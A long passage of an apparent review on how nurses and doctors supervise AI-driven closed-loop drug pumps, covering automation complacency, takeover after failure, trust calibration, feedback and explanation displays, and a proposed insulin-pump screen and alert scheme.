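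None of this evidence comes from a bedside. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and the few experts worked in fields such as aviation. Nurses should find a failure easier to spot, because they have years of training, colleagues nearby and a patient who may look ill. But they may wait several years for the automation to fail, compared with perhaps an hour in an experiment, and they also have to diagnose the patient as well as the pump.

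More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning think experiments like these can't reliably predict how people will perform in complex technological systems, because those systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. This is a good reason not to treat the correlations as forecasts for an ICU, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, since unpredictability also makes it harder to be confident that a nurse will take over successfully.

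### Nurses using software that chose the insulin dose

*Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management* (Rosen, Romig and colleagues, 2021) studied a task much closer to bedside care. Twenty critical care nurses at Johns Hopkins each managed insulin in 12 simulated scenarios. In six, the nurse looked up the glucose results, worked out the dose from the paper protocol and programmed the pump. In the other six, software retrieved the results and calculated the dose, and the nurse accepted or changed it and confirmed the rate at the pump. The nurses switched methods after every three scenarios.

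The nurses made 20 errors in 120 scenarios by hand and none in 120 with the software. They took an average of 54 seconds with the software, compared with 83 by hand. Their average workload score on a standard questionnaire fell from 10.2 to 6.3.

Those results are impressive, particularly since the nurses knew that the researchers were measuring their performance and had no other patients to distract them. But if the attempts were independent, zero errors in 120 attempts would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%. For a patient whose dose changes every hour, that rate could mean more than one error every two days.

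Rosen and colleagues counted as an error any rate that differed from the protocol's, which was the rate the software was designed to calculate. The experiment shows that software follows a protocol more accurately than a nurse with a lookup table, but not whether a nurse would notice a wrong glucose reading or a patient for whom the protocol was unsuitable. All the scenarios stayed within the range where the protocol applied, and none required the nurse to stop the infusion.

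The researchers measured errors, workload, trust and ease of use. They did not measure situational awareness, and they say they did not design the study to do so. They also did not test whether nurses could take over after the software failed. After the second block of scenarios with each method, nurses trusted the software significantly more than the manual system. The software had never been wrong, so this result can't show whether their trust was calibrated.

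In the discussion afterwards, all 20 nurses thought the software would be helpful, and 15 thought it safer than the manual system. But some worried that it might make clinicians lazy, erode their skills, or leave them less aware of patients' conditions and trends. Others worried about the connections between the glucose meter, the health record and the pump.

Rosen and colleagues left the second nurse's check out of both conditions, so they compared the software with one nurse working alone. They suggest that the software could make the second check unnecessary, but their evidence doesn't show this, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether the software is safer than two nurses. A second nurse may also notice a problem that has nothing to do with arithmetic, such as a blood sample taken from the wrong line.

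### Doctors who know that something may be wrong

In the sepsis simulation described earlier, doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses that a machine was about to give. The conditions made unsafe doses unusually easy to spot, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of how many of a pump's failures clinicians would catch.

A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such extreme doses could have exaggerated how often doctors would stop them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The researchers also told participants that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, and asked them about every dose. A nurse supervising a pump may see thousands of acceptable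 doses before an unsafe one, and nobody asks the nurse whether to stop it.

The simulation therefore tested judgement much more than vigilance. It measured which unsafe recommendations doctors would stop, and used eye-tracking to record where they looked. It didn't measure how well they understood the patient or whether they could take over after a failure, because they made only one decision per patient and it had no later consequences.

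Festor and colleagues tested whether a coworker's opinion, a common influence on wards, would sway doctors. For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, a researcher playing a nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors changed from stopping the dose to allowing it, and both were junior.

Junior doctors were also much more likely to ask for a second opinion, doing so in 70% of cases compared with 28% for senior doctors. Across the whole group, requests rose from 40% before the doctors saw any recommendation to 57% after they saw an unsafe one. This is reassuring about junior staff as long as someone senior is available, which may not be the case at night.

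The experiment may also have tested the wrong clinicians. Festor and colleagues mention that ICU doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. A nurse would therefore do most of the work of supervising a closed-loop pump, but the only nurse in this experiment was a scripted role.

### Anaesthetists and closed-loop anaesthesia

In anaesthesia, clinicians have treated real patients with pumps that set their own rates. In a typical system, a monitor calculates the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100, from the patient's brain waves. A controller then adjusts the infusion rate of the anaesthetic propofol to keep the BIS near a target, often 50.

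Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three hospitals to have their propofol adjusted by a closed-loop system or by an anaesthetist. The closed-loop system did better. The primary outcome was a "global score", which adds the typical error to a measure of fluctuation and divides the sum by the percentage of time in the target range, so a lower score means better control.

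Other trials also favored closed-loop control. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* cites a trial with 242 patients in which closed-loop control kept the BIS within 10 points of its target for considerably longer than manual control did. According to *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial with 42 older children also found more time in the target range with closed-loop control. In another trial, with 40 children having heart surgery, the two methods kept the BIS in a similar range, but the closed-loop group needed less propofol.

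These outcomes measure how well the drug was controlled and provide very little evidence about supervision. If the pump worked, the global score would be the same whether the anaesthetist was following the infusion closely or had stopped thinking about it. The score includes no measure of workload, awareness or takeover.

Closed-loop control probably leaves an anaesthetist with fewer adjustments to make, but not necessarily less work. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An anaesthetist who doesn't trust the pump could end up doing both too.

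Even good evidence from anaesthesia would apply only partly to an ICU. An anaesthetist usually stays with one patient for an operation lasting a few hours, whereas an ICU pump may run for days, through several changes of nurse. The nurse who has to take over from the pump may not have seen the patient before that shift.

None of these clinical studies can show how often automated infusions go wrong unnoticed on wards. An experiment with 20 nurses or a trial with 180 patients is far too small to detect a failure that happens once in thousands of doses. Researchers are also present during these studies and may notice a fault before the staff do.

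### Isn't manual control worse?

Nurses also make many mistakes by hand, which is a fair argument for automation. Rosen and colleagues cite a study that found up to 185.9 insulin errors per 1,000 patient-days of treatment, or about one every five days for each patient. In their own simulation, one in six manual doses was wrong. Six of the 20 errors changed the rate in the wrong direction, and in two others the nurse stopped or paused the insulin when the protocol required an increase.

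Nurses don't always check on time either. *Tight glycaemic control*, an observational study of an insulin protocol with computerised decision support, found that 47% of glucose tests fell outside the protocol's time frame, possibly because of the extra work for nurses. Practice may also differ between units. In *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, a 2026 survey, nurses reported different thresholds for starting insulin, methods of measuring glucose and intervals between tests.

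So supervised automation should be compared with real nurses, who sometimes miss hourly tests. The case that automation reduces dosing errors is strong, but the effect on patients is less clear. In *Tight glycaemic control*, testing on time was not associated with better glucose control, and 13 of the 20 manual errors in the simulation were no larger than 1 unit an hour. Rosen and colleagues think errors of that size are unlikely to cause severely high or low glucose before the nurse tests again an hour later.

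Manual errors are frequent but often small, and the next test gives the nurse a chance to correct them. Unnoticed pump failures are rarer but can last longer, and may affect several readings and doses before anyone intervenes. To find out which is worse, researchers would have to compare pumps under their usual supervision with nurses doing their usual double-checks, over enough shifts to include some failures. Counting only calculation errors would favour the pump, because calculation is what software does best.

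The objection also doesn't address the problem of takeover. Even if a hospital is right to introduce an AI-driven pump because it prevents many ordinary errors, it still needs nurses who can manage insulin safely when the pump fails.

### Does the word "complacency" blame the nurse?

After an accident, people can easily use the word "complacent" to criticize someone's character. An investigator who knows that the sensor stuck at 3:00 can see that the nurse should have taken a blood sample at 3:30. But at 3:30 the nurse had a normal reading, a patient who looked well, and probably something more urgent to do.

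Checking less often can also be a sensible decision. If it takes 100 hours of checks to find one fault, a nurse may do more good by spending some of those hours with a patient who is visibly deteriorating. It would be fair to call the nurse complacent only if they checked less often than a well-informed person with the same workload would. To judge this, an investigator would need to know how often the pump fails, how quickly a failure causes harm and what else the nurse had to do. A nurse on shift may know only the last of these.

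Bainbridge puts much of the responsibility on designers. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, often an arbitrary collection with little support. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to specialists who study such systems, arguing that they tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. The ICU nurses who decide which infusions need a thorough second check are an example. If a hospital made every check identical, it could lose the judgement that leads a nurse to look harder when something seems wrong.

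Rosen and colleagues point out that experience can also make people overconfident without automation, either in themselves or in a colleague who is supposed to catch their mistakes. In their simulation, nurses who used the insulin protocol more than once a week made errors in 22% of manual scenarios, compared with 15% for those who used it about once a month. The more frequent users were only three nurses who made about four errors in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

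A word for reduced monitoring is still useful, because a fault lasts longer if nobody checks the pump, whoever is to blame. But the word describes what the nurse did without explaining why. If a hospital depends on hourly checks to catch a failing pump, it has to give nurses time to make them. Telling nurses to be more vigilant while assigning them a second patient would only make it easier to blame them afterwards.

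## Does seeing what the AI is doing improve awareness and trust?

If nurses can't check a pump that almost never fails every hour, a hospital could try to make each glance at it more informative. Sujan and colleagues proposed continuous feedback with this aim, to build both awareness and trust. But a display can improve one without the other. One nurse may learn from the screen that the pump has no record of a stopped feed, and rightly trust it less. Another may find a tidy screen reassuring but know no more about the patient than before.

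Most of the relevant experiments tested software that advises clinicians, and they measured trust far more often than awareness. They provide some evidence that a few kinds of feedback help, but none tested nurses supervising a pump that set its own rate.

### Trust that matches what the pump can do

The standard account of calibrated trust is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviews research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. They treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or device will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A nurse's beliefs about the pump shape this attitude, which in turn shapes what the nurse intends to do. Reliance also depends on circumstances, such as whether automatic control is worth setting up for a patient who is leaving the unit in an hour.

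Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before they ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples of both. Operators relied too heavily on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software failures severely harmed patients. But clinicians override many medication warnings because the warnings are so frequent and so rarely specific to the patient.

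A nurse's trust in a pump can match its average accuracy and still be too high or too low in particular situations. Suppose a pump sets a suitable insulin rate in 99% of ordinary hours, but in only 80% of the hours just after a feed starts or stops, which make up a tenth of the total. Overall, it is right about 97% of the time. A nurse who always expects it to be right 97% of the time is calibrated on average, but trusts it slightly too little in ordinary hours and far too much after a feed starts or stops.

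In 100 hours, this pump would set about three unsuitable rates, two of them in the ten hours after a feed change. A nurse with time for ten careful checks would find about seven times as many unsuitable rates by checking those ten hours as by checking ten hours at random. In Lee and See's terms, resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Feedback that improved either would show the nurse when to check, even if the nurse's average trust stayed the same.

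### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose feed and stress raise a patient's glucose by 6 mmol/L an hour, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 1, so the patient needs 6 units an hour. A connector comes loose and a third of the insulin leaks out. The pump raises the rate to 9 units an hour, of which 6 reach the patient, and glucose stays at 8 mmol/L. A nurse who trusts the pump too much sees the 8 and moves on. When a colleague later tightens the connector, all 9 units reach the patient, and glucose starts falling by 3 mmol/L an hour.

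In a second patient the connector is sound, but a worsening infection has made insulin a third less effective. This patient does need 9 units an hour. A nurse who trusts the pump too little decides that 9 is far too high and overrides it with 6. Glucose then rises by 2 mmol/L an hour and reaches 12 after two hours. The nurse may blame the pump, switch it off and go back to the error-prone lookup tables.

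The screen showed a glucose of 8 and insulin at 9 units an hour for both patients. Encouraging the nurses to trust the pump more would have helped the second patient but made things worse for the first. Both nurses needed a reason to inspect the line, and then they needed to believe what they found.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support appropriate trust: how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. The pump could show clinicians its past forecasts next to the actual readings, the data it uses to calculate a rate, and which patients it is meant for.

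### Norman's argument about feedback

In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and the plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. This closely resembles the case of the patient bleeding on a closed-loop noradrenaline pump, which can hide the blood loss by compensating for the falling blood pressure.

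In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this incident to argue that people were blaming automation for a problem of poor design. In his view, automatic equipment usually does its job well but does not give the people in charge enough feedback while doing it, so they have to catch up at the moment it fails.

Norman supports this with two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to an autopilot, which silently corrects a growing imbalance. In the other, the captain hands control to a first officer, who would probably remark that the plane needed more and more correction and wonder why. The captain has stopped flying the plane in both cases, but knows about the problem only in the second. Norman concludes that automation doesn't have to leave people out of the loop.

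His argument fits the noradrenaline pump well. Doubling the dose in an hour is the sort of thing a colleague would mention. A pump could easily be programmed to display a message about it, since the software only has to compare the current rate with the rate an hour earlier.

However, Norman's own cases suggest that the solution is harder than it sounds. In one case, reported in 1987, an autopilot corrected for a massive fuel leak by slowly turning the control wheel in front of the pilots. All three crew members could see the wheel, but neither pilot noticed it turning until the second officer pointed out a puzzling fuel gauge. Norman acknowledges that feedback was potentially available in his cases but people did not attend to it properly. Similarly, a pump's screen displays the infusion rate, but clinicians may not attend to it.

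The imagined first officer recognises that the corrections are unusual and chooses a good moment to mention them. A pump would need similar judgement to treat a doubled noradrenaline dose as expected after extra sedation but alarming after abdominal surgery. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to present feedback this naturally, and warned against simply adding alarms.

Human colleagues don't always provide it either. Norman's third case is a commuter plane that crashed in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated at the controls. The first officer didn't realise, partly because the captain hardly ever answered him anyway. When United Airlines had captains fake a subtle incapacitation in a simulator, the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The crash supports Norman's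 point that people can lose track of a situation without any automation, but it also suggests that the chatty first officer in the thought experiment is rather idealised.

In a later essay, Norman described automation as most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because supervisors become complacent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that inadequate feedback is the main problem, since a complacent supervisor may not read the feedback. Endsley and Kiris's point about passive monitoring raises a similar difficulty, since a supervisor with a better screen still receives information passively.

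Norman is probably right that automation that compensates silently makes failures harder to handle. His stronger claim, that the fault lies in the feedback and not the automation, rests on accident reports and thought experiments. Testing it would require comparing the same automation with and without good feedback, which neither his cases nor the takeover experiments described earlier did.

### Showing the drug and its predicted effect

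The closest such test with infused drugs comes from anaesthesia, although the clinicians still chose the doses. An anaesthetist can see the infusion rate, but the drug's effect depends on its concentration in the brain, which lags behind the rate. Albert, Drews and colleagues explain in *Facilitation of anesthetic administration during simulated surgeries with a drug display* that no monitor then showed the concentrations of intravenous drugs. Their display used real-time estimates from pharmacokinetic models, which describe how a drug spreads through the body and leaves it, and can estimate past, present and future concentrations.

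The same research group tested the idea in *Development and evaluation of a graphical anesthesia drug display* (Syroid, Agutter and colleagues, 2002). The display changed how participants practised in simulation, and they rated it a useful addition to anaesthesia monitoring. Most feedback has not changed practice, though the change here was not necessarily an improvement.

In *Evaluation of a graphical cardiovascular display in a high fidelity simulator*, Drews, Agutter and colleagues (2003) tested whether showing clinicians heart and circulation data as a picture, designed to make relationships between the measurements stand out, helps them detect, diagnose and treat critical events. The results gave "some support" to this hypothesis. A review of such displays, *The right picture is worth a thousand numbers*, concludes that they can increase anaesthetists' situational awareness, but cites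 a lack of conclusive clinical evidence as one reason hospitals were slow to adopt them.

A similar display would probably help with insulin. The earlier patient seems safe with a glucose of 7 mmol/L but received 10 units of insulin in the past hour. If 5 of those units have yet to act and each lowers glucose by 1.5 mmol/L, they will lower it by 7.5 mmol/L even if the pump gives no more. With the feed off and stress adding only 2 mmol/L an hour, glucose could fall to 1.5 mmol/L within the hour. Few nurses would work this out at the bedside, but a falling line on a graph would make it obvious. In Endsley's terms, the graph would support projection, whereas most pump screens support only perception.

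The anaesthetists in these simulations had to choose the next dose, which gave them a reason to study the display. A nurse supervising a closed-loop pump has no dose to choose and may look at the same display much less.

### Showing the AI's uncertainty

A pump could also show how sure its software is. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 licensed American pharmacists, who checked online whether a picture of a filled medicine bottle matched a reference picture. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting them. Half of the pharmacists also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities that the AI had calculated for its identification of the drug. A narrow green bar meant that the AI was consistently confident, and a wide spread of colours meant that it was not.

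The researchers chose the bottles so that the AI would be right 82% of the time.

| | AI recommended accepting | AI recommended rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle filled correctly (76) | 60 | 16 |
| Bottle filled wrongly (24) | 2 | 22 |

After each bottle, the pharmacists learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. By the end, those who saw the histogram trusted the AI more than those who did not. Kim and colleagues tested this difference with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction, and got a P value of 0.04. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Averaged over the whole session, trust was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that was not significant even on the one-tailed test.

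With the histogram, the pharmacists' trust rose more after the AI accepted a correct bottle and fell more after it accepted a wrong one. The larger fall seems sensible, because the histogram had shown high confidence in those wrong cases.

But trust also fell when the AI correctly rejected a wrong bottle, if the pharmacist could see the histogram. In 16 of those 22 cases, the histogram showed a wide spread, meaning the AI was uncertain. The pharmacists trusted the AI less for displaying this uncertainty, even though it was right. Without the histogram, the same correct rejections increased trust. A manufacturer that wanted high trust scores would have a reason to hide the histogram.

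Kim and colleagues did not analyse accuracy or speed, so their study doesn't show whether the histogram helped pharmacists catch more wrong bottles. It also doesn't show whether pharmacists' trust was well calibrated. The AI was right in 97% of the cases where it accepted a bottle (60 of 62), but in only 58% of those where it rejected one (22 of 38). A pharmacist with well-calibrated trust would therefore rely on its acceptances much more than its rejections, but a single general rating of trust can't measure that difference.

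One pharmacist described slowing down when the plot turned red and yellow, which is how feedback on uncertainty ought to work. Such feedback could help a nurse decide when to take an extra blood sample. It would not help when the pump's software is wrong but shows low uncertainty. For example, if a sensor were stuck at 8 mmol/L, the steady readings could easily lower the uncertainty that the software calculates.

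### Showing the AI's reasons

In the 2023 prescribing experiment with written cases, Nagendran and colleagues explained some of the suggested doses by listing the patient data that had most influenced the AI. The explanation did not make the suggestions more influential, as doctors' fluid doses moved by 85 ml an hour with it and 90 ml an hour without it. Doctors also took about the same time per case, 83 seconds with the explanation and 79 without.

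One possible reason is that the explanations were poor. Some doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. The cases had no agreed correct dose, so the experiment could measure whether explanations made the AI more persuasive, but not whether they helped doctors recognise bad advice.

The ICU sepsis simulation came closer to that. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the simulation's doctors looked. The screen showed four explanations at once, covering similar past cases, the estimated value of different doses, predicted mortality and the most influential data. If explanations help doctors reject dangerous advice, one might expect doctors to study them more when they receive such advice.

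Doctors' eyes rested on an explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. The researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance, and a later calculation suggested that they had too few doctors to do so. Most of the extra attention went to the recommended dose itself. The doctors probably recognised the extreme doses without needing an explanation, but the study is too small to rule out that the explanations helped.

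Studies of other drugs are not much more encouraging. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) gave clinicians written cases with correct or deliberately incorrect antidepressant recommendations, paired with different explanations. According to Nagendran and colleagues' summary, the explanations did not protect clinicians from the bad advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested insulin advice on eight clinicians using 40 patients' records, and reported a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

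Other evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Of the 53 studies in the review that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these improved understanding or accuracy, but 22 found that some formats increased mental workload or led to over-reliance. At least seven studies found both, since the two counts add up to 60.

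Whether the clinician can check the AI's reason probably matters most. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports, from a study of AI-assisted chest X-ray reading, that verifiable explanations help people go back to the image. A nurse can do something similar with a pump. In the earlier stopped-feed example, the pump mistook the fall in glucose for an increase in insulin sensitivity. If the screen gave "patient more sensitive to insulin" as the reason for the new rate, a nurse who had just stopped the feed would recognise the mistake at once. A list attributing 60% of the decision to recent glucose and 15% to kidney function would not help the nurse recognise it.

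So an explanation can be useful because it is wrong. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that incorrect advice may still prompt a clinician to run a test or arrange a follow-up. Experiments that only record whether someone accepted the advice miss this effect.

### What clinicians report and what they do

Clinicians' opinions of feedback are a poor guide to its effects. In the 2023 experiment, doctors rated the explanations at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the simulation, doctors rated explanations favourably, at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Doctors who rated the explanations highly did not follow the explained advice more closely in the experiment or look at the explanations more in the simulation.

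In healthcare AI, far more studies have measured how clinicians feel about a system than how they use it. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust. Of those 57, 28 reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI, and 11 reported favourable changes in behaviour.

Only 17 of the 57 studies observed behaviour, while 41 used questionnaires or other self-reports, so the results don't establish that trust usually rises without changing what people do. If all 11 favourable results came from those 17 studies, behaviour improved in most of the studies that observed it. The reviewers say the literature can't show how far stated trust and actual reliance diverge, or in which direction.

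The review counts fewer overrides and fewer second opinions among the favourable changes, which they are if the AI is right. But the nurse who left the pump alone while insulin leaked onto the sheet would also have lowered the override rate.

Safety depends on how well trust is calibrated, but only six studies measured calibration directly, for example by comparing reliance on the AI with whether it was correct. The review credits 11 studies with finding well-calibrated trust, so at least five of them must have inferred it from something else. Another ten studies reported problems such as clinicians accepting wrong advice, ignoring alerts, or losing trust sharply after seeing an error, even though the system was still performing as expected.

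### How feedback can backfire

Feedback can reassure a nurse when it shouldn't. With the feed stopped, the patient with 5 units of insulin still to act and a glucose of 7 mmol/L could fall to 1.5 in an hour. But if the pump's model still includes the feed, adding 4 mmol/L, its graph would predict 5.5. That smooth line within the safe range may reassure a nurse who might otherwise have worried about the stopped feed. The forecast and the dose come from the same model, so the forecast isn't an independent check on the dose.

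Feedback also takes time to read. A pump that adjusts its rate every five minutes makes 144 changes in a 12-hour shift. If a nurse spent ten seconds reading an explanation of each change, that would take 24 minutes, or nearly two and a half hours for a patient on six such infusions. Nurses would sensibly stop reading and then miss an important explanation. The extra workload may also affect trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich et al., 2025) lists one study in which clinicians trusted an AI less as their mental workload increased, and another in which explanations did not increase biochemistry staff's trust in an AI.

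Most worryingly, a convincing explanation may make bad advice more acceptable. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) describe a non-clinical experiment in which people changed their answers more when the AI gave an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. They suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may have reassured people. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 3 of the 11 studies in which clinicians' behaviour changed also linked the change to over-reliance or similar biases, especially when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. Both conditions could easily occur in a busy ICU at night.

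Better information can also lead to more caution than patients need. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Centor score, an established checklist for deciding whether a sore throat is likely to be a strep infection. Accuracy improved with the AI advice, but participants also recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of the patients without strep when the AI explained which features had influenced it, compared with 30% when they used the checklist. This rate did not differ significantly between the forms of AI support tested, so the explanation may not be the cause. An unnecessary throat swab does little harm, but similar caution with an infusion pump could lead a clinician to override a correct dose.

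### From a single recommendation to a pump that keeps acting

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI extends the older research on automation without invalidating it. In their view, a neural network that controls the heating leaves people unsure when the heating will switch on, a familiar problem that the opaque software makes worse. Their model is a conceptual proposal that nobody has yet validated, but the general point is reasonable and supports applying the ideas of Lee and See and of Norman to an AI-driven pump.

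Applying findings from one AI role to another is riskier. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues warn that results from an AI acting as an assistant may not hold for one acting as an alert system or an expert colleague, even if researchers use the same measures of trust. An AI-driven pump differs from an assistant even more than those roles do, because it acts without waiting for the clinician to decide.

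| What the clinician sees | What it has some support for | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration and predicted effect | Changing how clinicians give drugs | Simulated anaesthesia, with the clinician choosing doses |
| Circulation data as a picture | Detecting and treating critical events | A simulator |
| The AI's uncertainty | Trust that responds more to each result | Pharmacists checking pictures of pills |
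| The AI's reasons | Judging advice correctly, with mixed results | Mostly written cases and image reading |
| A remark that the automation is correcting more than usual | Noticing a hidden problem | Aviation incidents and thought experiments |

The graphical displays have the strongest case for improving awareness, because they show how a dose relates to its effect over time, which a supervising nurse also has to understand. The research on showing uncertainty and reasons is mainly about trust in a single recommendation. In those experiments, clinicians had to respond to the software's advice. A nurse on a ward would have many other things to attend to, and could ignore a pump's feedback for hours without obvious consequences.

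Kim's pharmacists also learned after every bottle whether the AI had been right. Nurses rarely get such feedback, because a glucose of 8 doesn't show whether the pump based the dose on a correct model of the patient or was compensating for a leak. Without this feedback, a nurse may become more confident in a pump over months of use without getting better at judging how far to trust it. A pump that recorded its forecasts could provide some of it, particularly after a feed change or a new drug, when a mistaken model would start to predict wrongly.

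## What should the pump show, and when should it alert or hand back control?

Designers have no tested screen to copy, but they could start from Endsley's three levels of situational awareness, which translate fairly directly into a display. To perceive what is happening, the nurse needs to see what the pump is giving now and what it has given over the past few hours. To comprehend it, the nurse needs to know why the rate changed and what assumptions about the patient the pump's model uses. To project ahead, the nurse needs a forecast of the next rate and some idea of how near the pump is to its limits.

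The FDA's 2023 guidance recommends that a closed-loop device show its mode, when it is nearing its safe limits, the current and past amounts of drug, and the reason for each change of mode. But its user-interface recommendations don't specifically mention the reason for each change of rate, the assumptions behind the rate, or a forecast. Nurses need this information more with a pump that learns, because no printed protocol will supply it. The FDA says the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and manufacturers are free to take a different approach.

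### A screen for the insulin patient

Suppose the SAM patient's infection is getting worse. The pump has raised the insulin steadily from 4 units an hour at 10:00 to 6 at 14:00, and has kept glucose at 8 mmol/L. As in the earlier example, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 1.5 mmol/L, a new rate takes 30 minutes to take effect, and the feed adds 4 mmol/L an hour. At 14:00 the screen could show these eight lines (all numbers are invented).

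| Line | What the nurse would read |
|---|---|
| Mode | Automatic since 07:10. Target 8 mmol/L, set by the ICU doctor at 07:05 |
| Glucose | 8.0 mmol/L, steady. Last blood sample 7.9 at 13:00 |
| Insulin now | 6 units an hour, up from 4 at 10:00 |
| Insulin given | 20 units in four hours, of which about 3 have yet to act |
| Reason for the increase | Glucose would have risen at the earlier rate. Cause not identified |
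| Assumptions | Feed running, last confirmed at 12:00. No steroid on record |
| Forecast for 15:00 | Glucose 8, insulin 6.5 units an hour |
| Limit | Maximum 8 units an hour, reached at about 18:00 on the present trend |

The pump should show the insulin rate as large as the glucose reading. A nurse glancing in from the doorway would then see that the dose has risen by half even though the glucose is normal, and would have a reason to come in.

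The stated reason for the increase deliberately leaves out the infection, because a leaking connector could produce the same readings. Naming the infection would be correct this time, but in another case it could lead a nurse not to check the line. The assumptions are probably the most useful part of the display, because a nurse at the bedside can check them in a few seconds.

Below the eight lines, the nurse needs a button to record that the feed has stopped. Changes or interruptions in nutrition are among the main causes of hypoglycaemia in hospital, according to *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management*. The scoping review *Interruptions of enteral nutrition in intensive care units* reports an average interruption rate of 48.3% for tube feeding, with two or three interruptions per patient totalling about 34 hours. Rates in the studies it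 covers range from 4.7% to 100%, partly because the studies define an interruption differently, but a pump designer should still expect staff to use this button often.

The button should accept a time, so that the pump can act before the feed stops. If the nurse records at 14:00 that the feed will stop at 14:30 for a scan, the pump can cut the insulin to about 3.3 units an hour straight away. The pump should display the new rate for the nurse to confirm, then request a blood sample, because the calculation relies on an estimate of insulin sensitivity that may be wrong. It should also give a reminder at the end of the scan, in case someone restarts the feed and forgets to record it.

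Hospitals can automate some of this. Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, tested Space GlucoseControl on 40 ICU patients in Graz and Zurich. The system links an insulin pump to two feeding pumps, which send every change in feeding to the dosing software. The software recommends a new insulin rate, and the insulin pump applies it once a nurse confirms. The software would detect that someone had switched off a feeding pump, but not that a scan was planned for half past two. A feeding pump may also keep running after the tube has slipped out, so the nurse would still need the button.

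One patient in that study had severe hypoglycaemia without any relevant change in feeding. The patient's glucose was 6.5 mmol/L, and the software advised continuing insulin at 6.4 units an hour and measuring again in four hours. After 90 minutes the nurse felt uneasy and measured 4.5, but did not enter the result. The insulin continued at the same rate, and at four hours the glucose was 2.1. Amrein and colleagues mainly blame the four-hour interval, but they also think the software would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin if it had received the 4.5. With a glucose meter that sent its results directly to the pump, the nurse would not have needed to enter the reading.

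Nurses also need a way to act on unease they can't yet explain. In the same study, they overruled 59 of the software's 3,285 recommendations, sometimes only because a rate made them uneasy, and 54 of those 59 changes lowered the dose. A "give less for now" button would cover most such cases. It would cap the insulin rate at a level the nurse chose, perhaps for an hour, while automatic control continued below it.

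### What deserves a sound

Most of what the pump does should appear only on the screen. A designer can decide what also calls for an alert or handing back control by asking what would happen if nobody responded before the nurse's next routine check on the patient.

An ordinary rate change needs no response, so the pump should show it on the continuous display, where the nurse will see it the next time they check.

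A quiet notice is for something the nurse should think about but that leaves the patient safe in the meantime. It could be a silent coloured marker on the screen and the nurse's handset that stays until a nurse responds. Examples include the insulin patient's dose rising by half in four hours and a run of wrong forecasts.

An alarm is for situations in which a patient could be harmed before the next routine check. It makes a sound, and its message includes the action needed.

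Sujan and colleagues give an example of the middle category. Their imaginary pump calculates a 70% probability that the patient needs a different insulin scale and a 30% probability that the present one is right. It switches scales and displays an "uncertainty marker" to alert the clinician. This seems sensible if such switches are rare. If the probability is often only 70%, the marker will be on for much of the day and nurses will stop looking at it.

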